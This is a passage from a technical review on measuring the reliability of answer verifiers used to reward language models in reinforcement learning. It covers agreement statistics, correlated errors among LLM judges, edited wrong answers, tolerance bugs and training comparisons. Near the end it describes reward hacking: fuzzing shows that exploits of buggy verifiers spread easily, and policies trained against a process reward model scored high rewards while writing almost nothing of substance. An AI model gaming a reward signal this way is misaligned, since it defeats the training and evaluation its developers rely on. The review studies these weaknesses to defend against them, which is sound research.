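
$P_o$ is the share of answers on which the two sides agree. $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each side accepted as many answers as it does now but chose them independently. The counts below are invented.

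| | Person accepts | Person rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Verifier rejects | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The verifier and the human experts agree on 92% of answers. Expected agreement by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56. If the verifier and the experts had each accepted half of the answers, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

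The low kappa reflects a real problem with the verifier. If the person's labels are all correct, the verifier accepts 40 of the 100 wrong answers, so its FPR is 40%. Its FNR is 4.4%, which gives a Youden index of 0.56, the same as kappa. The two are equal whenever the verifier and the person accept the same share of answers and the person's labels are treated as correct. For reinforcement learning, kappa is therefore much more informative than the 92% agreement. But it doesn't show whether the verifier more often accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones, so a study should also publish the number of answers that both accepted, both rejected, only the verifier accepted and only the person accepted.

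Kappa becomes unstable when nearly all answers fall into one class. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people gave identical scores on 97.05% of items for one measure, yet kappa was −0.01 because almost every item got the top score. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. In the invented example, AC1 would be about 0.90.

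### Human checks on the labels

Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to label their 8,000 test answers. They compared its judgments with those of two human annotators, who independently checked 1,000 answers, 200 from each of five datasets, against the references. Averaged over the two annotators, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.93 and its F1 was 0.98. If GPT-4o and the annotators accepted about the same share of answers, these figures imply that they disagreed on roughly 3% of them. Kappa was lowest, at 0.91, on Skywork-OR1 and on the general-science set, WebInstruct-Verified.

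The paper doesn't report how often the two annotators agreed with each other, so some of the 3% may be answers on which people would also disagree, rather than mistakes by GPT-4o.

A program can provide the trusted labels if the answers are simple enough. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), every problem had a whole-number answer, and math-verify determined which responses were really correct. A blind audit by hand agreed with math-verify on 195 of 200 responses. The other five were correct answers that the policy had not put in a box. Agreement was therefore 97.5%, or 99.7% when Lyu and colleagues weighted each group of responses by its actual size.

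Two annotators labelled another 150 responses, including attempts to exploit the verifier, and the program was right on all of them. With a sample of this size, the true error rate on such responses could still plausibly be as high as about 2%.

In *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used human labels to choose between judges. Their system rewrites mathematical problems to find versions that make a model fail. The judge checks that a rewrite kept the problem's meaning and that the model's answer was wrong. Three graduate-level annotators checked 150 reported failures from each candidate judge and decided by majority vote. They confirmed 98.00% of the failures reported by Qwen2.5-32B and 90.67% of those reported by GPT-4o-mini. Hou and colleagues chose Qwen2.5-32B because they wanted every reported failure to be real, even if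 the judge missed others.

A positive verdict here means that the model failed, so this precision differs from that of a verifier in reinforcement learning. A high value shows that the judge rarely reports a failure when the answer was correct, but not how often it accepts a wrong answer. Hou and colleagues measured that separately, in a comparison with human judgments on 400 ordinary answers. Rules accepted 93.4% of correct answers and 0.8% of wrong ones, while a language model accepted 95.6% and 2.4%. The Youden index (the first rate minus the second) is 0.93 for both, and the difference in wrong answers accepted comes from only about two answers.

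### Errors that pass through two steps

Huang and colleagues had annotators check GPT-4o's labels, then used those labels to estimate the small verifiers' accuracy. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also had people check a sample of a larger model's labels. Both studies' human agreement figures therefore measure agreement with the larger model, not with the small verifiers.

Suppose a large model mislabels 30 of 1,000 answers, and a small verifier disagrees with its labels on 50. The verifier appears to be 95% accurate. If it judged all 30 mislabelled answers correctly, then 30 of the 50 disagreements are the large model's errors and the verifier made only 20 mistakes. If it repeated all 30 errors, the 50 disagreements are also its mistakes, for a total of 80. Its true accuracy could therefore be from 92% to 98%. It would be about 97.9% if the two models' errors were independent, but a verifier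 trained on the large model's labels is likely to repeat some of its mistakes.

Labelling errors can matter more when correct answers are rare. Huang and colleagues tested small models on answers that math-verify had not accepted, about 17% of which GPT-4o labelled correct. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 such answers are correct, and that GPT-4o labels all of these correct, along with 25 of the 850 wrong answers (about 3%). A perfect verifier would then accept only 150 of the 175 answers labelled correct, so its measured recall would be 0.86.

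General-Verifier's measured recall on this set was also 0.86, and its precision was 0.90. Some of its apparent false negatives could be errors by GPT-4o, but the human check can't show how many because the annotators' sample came from the datasets as a whole.

Developers can avoid the second step by having people label the answers that the small verifier actually receives. If the verifier's false positive rate is 5%, an estimate of that rate from 300 wrong answers would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

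### Why a panel of models is not a panel of experts

Some studies rely on agreement between models instead of human labels. Xu and colleagues, for example, counted a rejected answer as correct if two large models both accepted it. The second model adds less if the two tend to make the same mistakes. If each accepts 5% of wrong answers, both accept 0.25% of them when their errors are independent, but 2.9% when the correlation between their errors is 0.56.

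Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These judges had to choose the better of two responses, and were right about 92% of the time on average. The number of independent votes that would carry as much information as $k$ correlated ones is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

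where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. For these three judges, that is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether nine large models from seven developers could tell if one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were worth about 2.18 independent ones. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Majority voting was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

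Using models from different developers lowered the average correlation only slightly, from about 0.44 between models from the same developer to 0.39. Asking the models to reason first raised the overall correlation to 0.456.

Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. People also share errors, but apparently fewer than models do. The comparison partly favours people, because the majority of human labels defined the correct answer. Some of the models' shared errors could be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Neither study tested reference matching, so the exact numbers may not apply to answer verifiers, but there is no good reason to assume that verifiers' errors are independent.

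Shared errors can also stay hidden if people check only the answers on which models disagree. Zheng and colleagues used disagreement among five models to select answers for their experts, and Yan and colleagues built their hard set in a similar way. This saves expert time and produces a difficult test, but nobody checks a wrong answer that all five models accept. In Kohli's data, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Finding such errors requires people to label a random sample that includes unanimous verdicts. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted labels to estimate each judge's accuracy and find shared mistakes.

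### Wrong reference answers

A verifier can have a high kappa with human experts and still withhold reward from correct responses, because both compare responses with a reference answer that may be wrong. If the reference answer is 12 but the correct answer is 15, a person asked whether a response of 15 matches the reference will say no, and so will a good verifier. These two judgments count as agreement in kappa.

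On that question the verifier's Youden index is at most zero, and it is negative if the policy ever answers 12.

Gupta and Joshi cite several estimates of how common such errors are. One study found that 16.4% of a model's answers marked wrong were correct, because the reference was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed. The same study found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of Text2SQL, a task that involves turning questions into database queries. In HumanEval, a programming test, 11% of the reference solutions are wrong. None of these figures measures the error rate for short mathematical reference answers, which could be much lower.

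### Finance, law, medicine and science

In professional work, a defensible reference answer may not be the only acceptable one. In *VADE*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) generated tasks from public documents such as company filings. Each task has a reference analysis and a list of about 12 required findings and 8 disqualifying errors. Two reviewers with finance backgrounds examined 186 tasks that had already passed several automatic checks and confirmed substantive problems in 12. Nine of the problems concerned fair scoring, which includes whether the list accepts reasonable alternative answers. A single expert reviewed 50 law tasks and found a problem in one.

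The judges in the same study, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, agreed with human reviewers on 96.7% of the individual items in 60 answers. They agreed on 81.7% of whole answers (kappa 0.63), which is the relevant figure for a pass-or-fail reward. An answer passes only if every item passes, so one disputed item can change the result.

In medicine, the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that agreement between LLM judges and experts ranged from 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. Agreement depended heavily on the standard used, as one judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

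Leaving out disputed cases can also make a judge look better. In *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer* (2026), two annotators compared 200 pairs of answers from medical handbooks and agreed on 146 of them (73%), for a kappa of 0.655. The judge's kappa of 0.842 was measured only on those 146 pairs, where it matched the annotators about 128 times. On the other 54, it could match at most one annotator. Its average agreement with a single annotator over all 200 pairs was therefore at most 77.5%, not far above the annotators' 73% agreement with each other.

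The medical study closest to answer verification is *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), in which gpt-5-mini checked responses to questions about medical images against reference answers. It agreed with a human labeller on 96.5% of 200 free-form responses (kappa 0.93). The labeller, one of the paper's authors, was not a medical expert, and no clinician reviewed the labels. The sample also had equal numbers of accepted and rejected responses, which makes a high kappa easier to reach. There is therefore very little direct evidence that small verifiers agree with practising experts in medicine, law and finance.

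Small verifiers have been tested on larger sets of science answers labelled by people with subject training, including 3,989 answers from Li and colleagues and 2,500 from Zheng and colleagues. Both sets give each answer a single final label, although scientists may disagree considerably before a label is settled. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts judged whether answers stated particular claims. The average kappa between two experts was 0.48, while two model judges averaged 0.59 and 0.55 with the experts. The researchers describe this as "alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it". The experts' agreement with each other was also below the minimum the researchers had set in advance for calling any judge adequate.

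## Generated wrong answers: reversed logic and altered numbers

Human labels cost money and cover only the mistakes that models have made. Developers can also create wrong answers by editing correct ones. Two kinds of edit suit answers that combine a figure with a conclusion. A logical reversal gives an answer the opposite meaning but keeps most of its words, for example by replacing "lowers" with "raises". A numerical perturbation changes a number enough to make the answer wrong. Because the developer knows what each edit changed, most of the edited answers don't need human labels.

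No published study appears to have tested a small verifier for reinforcement learning with exactly these two edits. El Mansouri and colleagues came close when they altered numbers in correct answers to estimate a verifier's error rates. The other evidence comes from related tasks, such as checking factual claims, judging chat responses and screening generated mathematics problems. Many of the judges in those studies were much larger models.

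### Building the set from one correct answer

Suppose a question asks what a payment of $1,000 due in ten years is worth today at 5% annual interest, and whether a higher rate would raise or lower that value. The value today is $1,000/1.05¹⁰, or $613.91. At 6% it would be $558.39, so a higher rate lowers it.

The developer starts with an answer known to be correct, ideally one that the policy generated, such as "The payment is worth $613.91 today, and a higher rate lowers that value."

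The next step is to make only one edit, because if an answer contained two, a developer could not tell which one led the verifier to reject it. For the reversal, "lowers" becomes "raises". Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, automated this step for long chat responses. They gave Gemini 3 Flash a user's question, a response and one of four kinds of error to insert, with instructions to change as little as possible. One kind, which they call logic operator reversal, flips a comparison, a true-or-false value, a condition or an order of events. In their example, an instruction to install software only if the user is an administrator becomes one to install it only if the user is not. The model also returns a log of the change and a rating of how hard the error is to spot, so a developer could report results for easy and hard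 reversals separately.

A program can alter numbers without a language model, for example by swapping two digits to turn $613.91 into $631.91. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a nonzero offset to whole-number answers and changes other numbers in proportion to their size.

The developer then confirms that each result is wrong. The figure of $631.91 would be right at a rate of about 4.7%, but at 5% it is 2.9% too high, too much to be a rounding difference. The calculation at 6% shows that "raises" is wrong.

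The set also needs controls that change an answer's form but not its meaning, such as "about $614" for $613.91. Without them, a verifier could get a perfect score by rejecting every answer that differs from the reference. Each edit that makes an answer wrong should have its own control. For example, replacing "lowers" with "reduces" tests whether the verifier reacts to the verb's meaning or to any change in wording.

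| Part of the answer that changes | Right verdict | Original words kept (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| "lowers" becomes "raises" | reject | 12 |
| "$613.91" becomes "$631.91" | reject | 12 |
| "$613.91" becomes "about $614" | accept | 12, with one word added |
| "lowers" becomes "reduces" | accept | 12 |

Finally, the verifier judges every version separately, given the question and the reference answer, and the developer reports the FPR for each type of edit along with recall on the controls. Pooling the types can hide a weakness. If a verifier accepts 4 of 200 altered numbers and 50 of 200 reversals, the rates are 2% and 25%, but the pooled rate is 13.5%. With only 200 answers per type, small differences between verifiers are weak evidence that one is better.

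A result from Gupta and Joshi shows why controls are needed. On test sets with artificially corrupted answers, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, accepted only 2.0% of the wrong answers but also rejected 39.2% of the correct ones, for a Youden index of just 0.59.

### Why one changed word is hard for a small model

Both wrong answers in the example keep 12 of the original 13 words. The control, "about $614", also keeps 12 but adds a word, so a verifier that relied mainly on shared words would rate both wrong answers at least as highly as the control.

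The verdict depends on one word or a few digits in an answer that otherwise matches the reference. Small models are also weak at arithmetic. If the reference is $613.91, telling it apart from $631.91 takes no calculation, but accepting $614 while rejecting $631.91 requires roughly estimating how far each figure is from the reference.

The best evidence on models of this size comes from fact-checking. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) gave Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters a claim and some evidence, and asked whether the claim was true. They then edited the numbers in the claims. Some edits made a true claim false, such as changing the US unemployment rate from 3.5% to "six percent" while the evidence still gave 3.5%. Other edits kept the claim true by writing the number in words, adding "about" or giving a range that contained it. The table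 shows how often three versions of Qwen3-8B judged originally true claims to be true after editing.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Accepted when the edit kept the claim true | Accepted when the edit made it false |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 85% | 37% |
| Trained on unedited claims | 96% | 91% |
| Trained on unedited and edited claims | 91% | 2% |

The second version is the most worrying. It was about 96% accurate on unedited claims, both true and false, so it would have looked excellent in an ordinary test. But it accepted nearly as many falsified claims as true ones, and its Youden index on the edited claims was only about 0.04. Aarnes and Setty conclude that it had learned to confirm the surface form of a claim instead of checking it against the evidence. A verifier trained only on ordinary model answers could plausibly develop the same weakness, although comparing a short answer with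 a reference is easier than reading evidence.

Detection rates depended heavily on the kind of edit. Without extra training, Qwen3-8B caught 87% of random replacement numbers, 70% of wrong numbers written in words and only 27% of edits that inverted a value. GPT-5.4 Pro, a far larger model, caught 39% of the inverted values. After training on all the edits, the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters caught 88% of false claims overall, and those with 4 and 8 billion caught 98%.

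A verifier whose only altered training examples contain wrong numbers can learn to reject correct rewrites too. A version of Qwen3-8B trained only on unedited claims and claims with random replacement numbers caught 98% of such replacements in testing. But it accepted only 58% of true claims with the word "about" added, and 18% of those that gave a correct range. Aarnes and Setty describe this as a learned reflex to distrust numbers. In the running example, a verifier trained this way would probably reject $631.91, but might also reject "about $614". Equivalent rewrites therefore belong in the training data as well as in the test.

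Aarnes and Setty took the model trained on every kind of edit and tested it on VitaminC, a dataset in which the claim stays fixed and the evidence changes. Its accuracy was 78%, compared with 91% for the model without extra training. In one typical error, it treated evidence of $24.9 million as support for the claim that a film had "grossed more than $25 million". The model was checking whether the two numbers were close, which had been enough for the edits it trained on. A model trained on both datasets reached 98% accuracy on each.

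### Who should compare the numbers

A verifier catches altered numbers far more reliably when it has the right ones to compare them with. In *An Evidence-Grounded Research Assistant for Functional Genomics and Drug Target Assessment* (Sokolova, Kosenkov and colleagues, 2025), one language model inserted errors into statements about genes and another checked the statements. With access to the database records behind each statement, the checker caught every contradiction and 92.1% of the wrong numbers. Without the records, it caught only 13.2% of the wrong numbers. These detection rates correspond only to the false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong statements accepted, because they exclude how often the checker flagged true statements.

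Giving a model the reference can also cause errors. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to mark responses to questions about images against a list of criteria. For criteria with an exact answer, the model copies out the value in the response without seeing the reference, and a program compares the two. On 250 wrong but plausible responses, this design had an FPR of 5.6%. The rate rose to 7.5% when the model could see the reference values, perhaps because it sometimes copied the reference instead of the value in the response. It was 7.1% when the model, rather than the program, made the comparison.

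These differences are small, but an ordinary test would not have revealed them. On regular responses, all three designs were between 94.6% and 95.3% accurate, and the design without the program was the most accurate.

The two studies are compatible. The system has to compare the response with the right value, but a program can do this instead of the language model. In the present-value question, the model could extract "$631.91" and "lowers" from an answer, and the program could check them against the stored figure and direction. The model would not have to notice two swapped digits, but someone would still have to decide how much rounding the program should allow.

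### When an edit fails to make a useful wrong answer

Reversing a statement in a correct answer can leave the answer correct. A language model told to reverse "a higher rate lowers that value" may change both parts and write "a lower rate raises that value", which is also true. The edit can also change a statement that isn't needed to answer the question. If the question was only about the value today, an answer of $613.91 with a false remark about interest rates would still match the reference, and a verifier that checks final answers should accept it.

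Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked 96 of their edited responses by hand. After the edit, 92.2% of the 64 responses to difficult prompts, mainly in programming, mathematics and logic, were clearly wrong, compared with only 59.4% of the 32 pieces of creative writing. An essay or story has fewer facts to get wrong, so reversing one statement may do no harm. The check pooled all four of their error types, so it does not give a separate rate for reversals.

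Answers that stay correct inflate the measured FPR. If a share $u$ of the supposedly wrong answers is actually correct, then

$$\text{measured FPR} = (1-u)\times\text{FPR} + u\times\text{recall}$$

If $u$ is 5%, the true FPR is 2% and recall is 95%, the measured FPR is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. If 40% of the edits had failed, as they did in the creative writing, even a perfect verifier would appear to accept 40% of wrong answers.

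Changing a number does not produce a wrong answer if the new number is within the allowed tolerance. For example, a verifier should not reject $613.92 when the reference answer is $613.91, since a penny's difference can come from rounding. The control, "about $614", is correct only if the question allows rounding to the nearest dollar. The xVerify prompt, which Lyu and colleagues reproduce, instructs the verifier to ignore differences in format between mathematically equivalent answers. Taken literally, this does not cover $614 and $613.91, which are different numbers. A developer should therefore decide on a rounding rule and put it in the verifier's prompt before counting a rejection of $614 as an error.

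An unnatural edit may be too easy to catch. If the original answer also explained that a higher rate makes future money count for less, changing only "lowers" to "raises" would make the answer contradict itself, and the verifier could reject it without using the reference. Aarnes and Setty included an extreme case, in which "#" symbols replaced the number. Qwen3-8B caught only 13% of these after training on all the other edits, but 100% when they were added to the training data, probably because the symbols are so easy to recognise.

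They also checked whether their models had just learned to spot signs of editing. Training helped most with small changes, improving accuracy by about 8 percentage points when the new number was within 25% of the old one, as in the change from $613.91 to $631.91, and by about 3 points when it was more than 100% away. If the models had just learned to spot signs of editing, training should have helped most with conspicuous changes.

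### Exact rewrites and the off-by-one threshold

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) avoids doubtful labels by using only edits that are mathematically certain to keep an answer correct or make it wrong. For example, 61391/100 equals 613.91 exactly, so rejecting it is a false negative, and no person needs to review the case. "About $614" would not qualify as a rewrite because it is approximate. Adding 1 to a correct whole-number answer always makes it wrong.

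Xin applied 43 kinds of edit to 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and collected 307,420 verdicts from four rule-based verifiers. Xin scored each verifier only on the forms it was designed to handle.

| Rule-based verifier | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Off-by-one answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 0% |
| Three-stage checker (string, number, algebra) | 87.3% | 16.0% |
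| math-verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 0% |
| math-verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 0% |

The default setting of math-verify accepted 79.9% of correct answers here, compared with an average of 93% in Huang and colleagues' tests. The mix of edits probably explains the difference. Spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93% of its failures, and adding a full stop to the end of a correct answer was often enough to make math-verify reject it. A developer could fix this fault in minutes. Policies may rarely format answers in these ways, so 79.9% is not an estimate of recall in training.

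The three-stage checker was right about every equivalent rewrite on which it returned a verdict, but it crashed or timed out on the other 12.7%. Xin counts these cases separately because a verifier that crashes on a wrong answer would otherwise get credit for rejecting it, as would a language model that writes something other than a verdict.

The checker's 16.0% FPR on off-by-one answers came entirely from problems with reference answers of 10,000 or more, where it accepted every such answer. Its relative tolerance of 0.0001 lets an answer differ from the reference by 0.01%. For a reference of 10,000 that is 1, so 10,001 passes. Off-by-one errors are common in counting problems, and the checker would reward them whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

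For $613.91, the same tolerance is about 6 cents. The checker would reject $614, which is 9 cents away, so one setting is too strict for the control and too loose for large whole numbers. A tolerance of 1% would accept $614 and still reject $631.91, but would also accept 10,100 for 10,000. Tolerances should therefore depend on the kind of answer. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) do this for the outputs of scientific software in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*. They match categories exactly and apply both absolute and relative tolerances to numbers. Their verifier agreed with people on 98.0% of 200 blinded cases.

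Exact methods work for numbers and algebra, but no simple program can certify that "reduces" means the same as "lowers" in every answer, or that a reversed sentence is false. In a practical test set, a program would certify the edits to numbers, and people would check at least a sample of the reversed sentences.

### How language models handle near-misses

The test closest in design to the one described here checked computer tasks instead of written answers. In *AgentSynth*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to decide from screenshots whether an AI agent had completed a task. To test this verifier, they edited runs that people had confirmed as successful. The near-misses narrowly failed the task, for instance by saving a file under almost the right name or in a similar-looking folder. The harmless variants changed only irrelevant details, such as the size of a window. The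 verifier accepted 12% of the near-misses and 94% of the harmless variants, for a Youden index of 0.82.

The verifier discriminates well, but it would still give the full reward to about one near-miss in eight. The result is also weak evidence about small models that compare text, since this verifier ran on large models and had to interpret images.

VeRA uses altered numbers for a different purpose, to check newly generated problems. It turns existing mathematics problems into programs that generate new problems and calculate their answers. When it makes a problem harder, there is no known answer to check the program against. Cheng and colleagues therefore have GPT-5 judge five trials in shuffled order, two with the program's answer and three with an altered one. The new problem passes if at least four of the five verdicts are right.

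Because each problem mixes correct and perturbed answers, a judge cannot pass it by giving the same verdict every time. A judge that accepts every answer gets two verdicts right, and one that rejects every answer gets three. A judge that guessed at random would still pass 19% of problems.

Cheng and colleagues chose the threshold using 50 competition problems that people had judged. Requiring at least four of the five verdicts to be right let through one problem that should have failed and rejected three that should have passed. Requiring all five let none through but rejected fourteen that should have passed. Probability explains much of the difference, since a judge that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets at least four of five right in 92% of cases but all five in only 59%.

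The threshold works for filtering problems, but it is too lenient for testing a verifier. A judge that accepted one of the three wrong answers to every problem would have an FPR of 33% and could still pass every problem. A developer who borrowed the format would need to count every verdict. For the present-value question, the two correct trials could use $613.91 and "about $614". The three wrong ones could use $631.91, the reversed sentence and $558.39, which is the value at 6% and a mistake that a policy might make.

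### Precision depends on the mix

Precision depends on the share of answers that are correct, which the developer of a generated test set chooses. With the rates Xie and colleagues measured, precision is 89% if half of the cases are harmless variants and 47% if a tenth are.

Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of claims in the test. In a Spanish test by Aarnes and Setty, 95.8% of the claims were false. Training on edited claims raised overall accuracy only from 96.4% to 97.4%, but accuracy on true claims that an edit had made false rose from 73.7% to 97.1%. The many claims that were false from the start hid most of this improvement. The 73.7% figure is uncertain because the untrained model gave a readable verdict on only about a quarter of those edited claims.

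FPR avoids this problem, but it still depends on which wrong answers are in the set. Suppose a verifier accepts 12% of near-misses and 1% of other wrong answers. The verifier's FPR in training is 2.1% if a tenth of the policy's wrong answers are near-misses, and 6.5% if half are. A developer can estimate that share by reading a sample of the policy's mistakes and weight the results for each edit accordingly.

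### A fixed test and a policy that learns

A policy's wrong answers will rarely be one-word edits of correct ones, and this affects how well a judge performs. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed Gemini 3.1 Pro an original response beside its logically reversed version, it preferred the original 99.2% of the time. The difference stood out because the two texts were almost identical. They then had models revise the corrupted responses. In 205 cases, a revision by Gemini 3 Flash using user feedback fixed the inserted error, while a revision without feedback did not. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the fixed version in only 54.6% of these cases. They were unusually hard, because a capable model had failed to fix them without feedback, and they covered all four error types, not just reversed logic. Still, a judge that reliably spots a reversed word in otherwise matching texts may miss the same error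 when the surrounding wording also differs.

Training also searches for a verifier's errors in a way that a fixed test does not. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) imitates this search with fuzzing, a software-testing method in which a program tries many altered inputs to find one that breaks the software. Ray sends each altered answer to the verifier under test and to a stricter one, and records the cases that only the first accepts. Some of the verifiers contained deliberate bugs. One took the first number it found, so it would accept an answer that mentioned the correct amount, $613.91, but ended with "Final answer: $631.91". It accepted 83% of the wrong answers to simple arithmetic questions. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and a tighter numerical tolerance reduced it to zero.

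Ray then kept the answers that had fooled the buggy verifier and altered them again. After one round, the share of arithmetic cases that passed the buggy verifier and failed the strict one rose from 51% to 100%. The share rose because the procedure selects for such cases, not because the verifier got worse. The rise does show that variations on a successful exploit usually work too, which makes a flaw easy for a policy to learn.

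The method also works on real software. Ray tested math-verify on 60 wrong answers and 40 correct ones, of which it accepted all the correct answers and ten of the wrong ones. Those ten contained the right value somewhere in the text but had no properly marked final answer, so whether they count as wrong depends on the task's rules. A stricter checker accepted none of the ten, but could read only 76% of the cases, compared with 90% for math-verify.

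Fuzzing covers more than a fixed list of edits, but it still tests only the kinds of alteration its designer thought of. Reversing the logic and changing numbers both produce wrong answers that resemble real attempts at the question. A policy in training may learn to earn reward in an entirely different way, such as by writing almost nothing.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) found a gap of this kind in process reward models, which score each step of a solution without a reference answer. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, was unaffected by harmless rewording and resisted a direct search for token strings that would raise its score. But policies trained against it learned to avoid errors by writing very little of substance. Across the study, policies reached rewards above 0.9 on competition problems while getting fewer than 4% of the answers right. A verifier with a reference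 answer should be harder to fool, but testing this requires a training run.

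## Training experiments: does a more accurate verifier train a better model?

To compare verifiers, researchers train the same policy on the same questions several times, changing only the verifier, and test each resulting policy on separate problems. This shows how a verifier's errors affect the trained model, which a labelled test set cannot show. But each run by Huang and colleagues took about three days on 32 high-end processors. Such long runs are probably why most groups have compared only a few verifiers, apparently with one run each.

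### Rules alone and hybrid verifiers

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepscaleR, a set of competition problems. One run used math-verify alone. In the others, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model rechecked every answer that math-verify rejected. The table gives the policy's percentage accuracy at the best point of each run.

| Benchmark | Before training | Rules alone | Rules + untrained model | Rules + General-Verifier | Rules + R1-Distill-Verifier |
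|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.8 | 93.3 | 92.5 | 93.0 |
| MATH-500 | 64.6 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 82.0 | 79.8 |
| Minerva | 25.7 | 37.5 | 41.2 | 43.0 | 40.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 40.9 | 40.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.3 | 15.3 | 20.4 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 36.9 | 62.3 | 64.1 | 65.2 | 62.2 |
| Average | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 55.6 |

The untrained model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had no special training as a verifier. Compared with rules alone, adding it raised the average by 2.3 points and training time by 25.7%. Longer training with rules alone did not close the gap. SimpleRL-Zoo, an earlier policy that started from the same model and trained on a tenth as much data, averaged 53.2. Using ten times as much data, and harder data, therefore raised the average less than adding the verifier did.

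More than a third of the 2.3-point gain comes from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems. Huang and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each problem, which removes much of the luck in individual attempts, but a rise of 5.1 points still amounts to only about one and a half more problems solved. However, AIME answers are always whole numbers, so the hybrid's policy did not score higher there just by writing answers in forms that a grader happened to accept.

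The trained policies did not rank in the same order as their verifiers had on labelled answers. General-Verifier recognised 86% of the correct answers that math-verify had rejected and the untrained model only 49%, yet the policies trained with them finished within 0.3 points of each other. R1-Distill-Verifier, a fine-tuned version of the untrained model, beat it on labelled answers, but its policy averaged only 0.6 points more than the one trained with rules alone. The next section explains what went wrong in that run. A further run with xVerify-3B as the second stage reached 21.7% accuracy on AIME 2024, the highest of all the runs, but Huang and colleagues published no other benchmark results for it.

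They repeated the comparison on two more training sets. The first two rows below give the average over the six math benchmarks, and the last row gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Training questions | Recall of math-verify | Before training | Rules alone | Rules + General-Verifier | Rules + R1-Distill-Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR | 0.94 | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
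| Skywork-OR1 | 0.88 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 0.47 | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

General-Verifier helped every time, and most on WebInstruct-Verified, where the rules rejected more than half of the correct answers. This suggests that it helps more where the rules reject more correct answers, but the 3.6-point gain on GPQA-Diamond is only about seven of its 198 questions. The two mathematical sets do not show the same trend. The rules rejected about twice as many correct answers on Skywork-OR1 as on DeepscaleR, but General-Verifier added about two points on both.

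### Where TinyV's gain comes from

TinyV is also the second stage of a hybrid verifier, where it rechecks answers that Prime Verifier has rejected. Xu and colleagues made it by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 159,000 labelled answers, half of them correct. They then used the hybrid to train two policies on 5,000 difficult questions, chosen because Prime Verifier had rejected correct answers to them.

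| Policy | Verifier | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prime Verifier | 58.6 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 31.7 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | with TinyV | 68.7 | 73.4 | 43.4 | 32.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Prime Verifier | 62.7 | 79.8 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | with TinyV | 69.1 | 80.8 | 53.0 | 37.0 | 60.0 |

The averages rose by 2.6 and 2.8 points, and each step took about 6% longer. Most of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues built from answers Prime Verifier gets wrong. Without it, the average gain is 0.2 points for the first policy and 1.6 for the second. The 1.6-point gain depends heavily on AMC, where the improvement amounts to four questions if the test has 83, which is consistent with the percentages.

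A language model graded HardVerify-Math, but Prime Verifier graded the other tests, which may hide some improvement on them. A policy that had learned to solve more problems with awkward answers would get little credit for it there. However, the training questions were ones on which Prime Verifier was known to fail, so TinyV would probably help less on an ordinary set.

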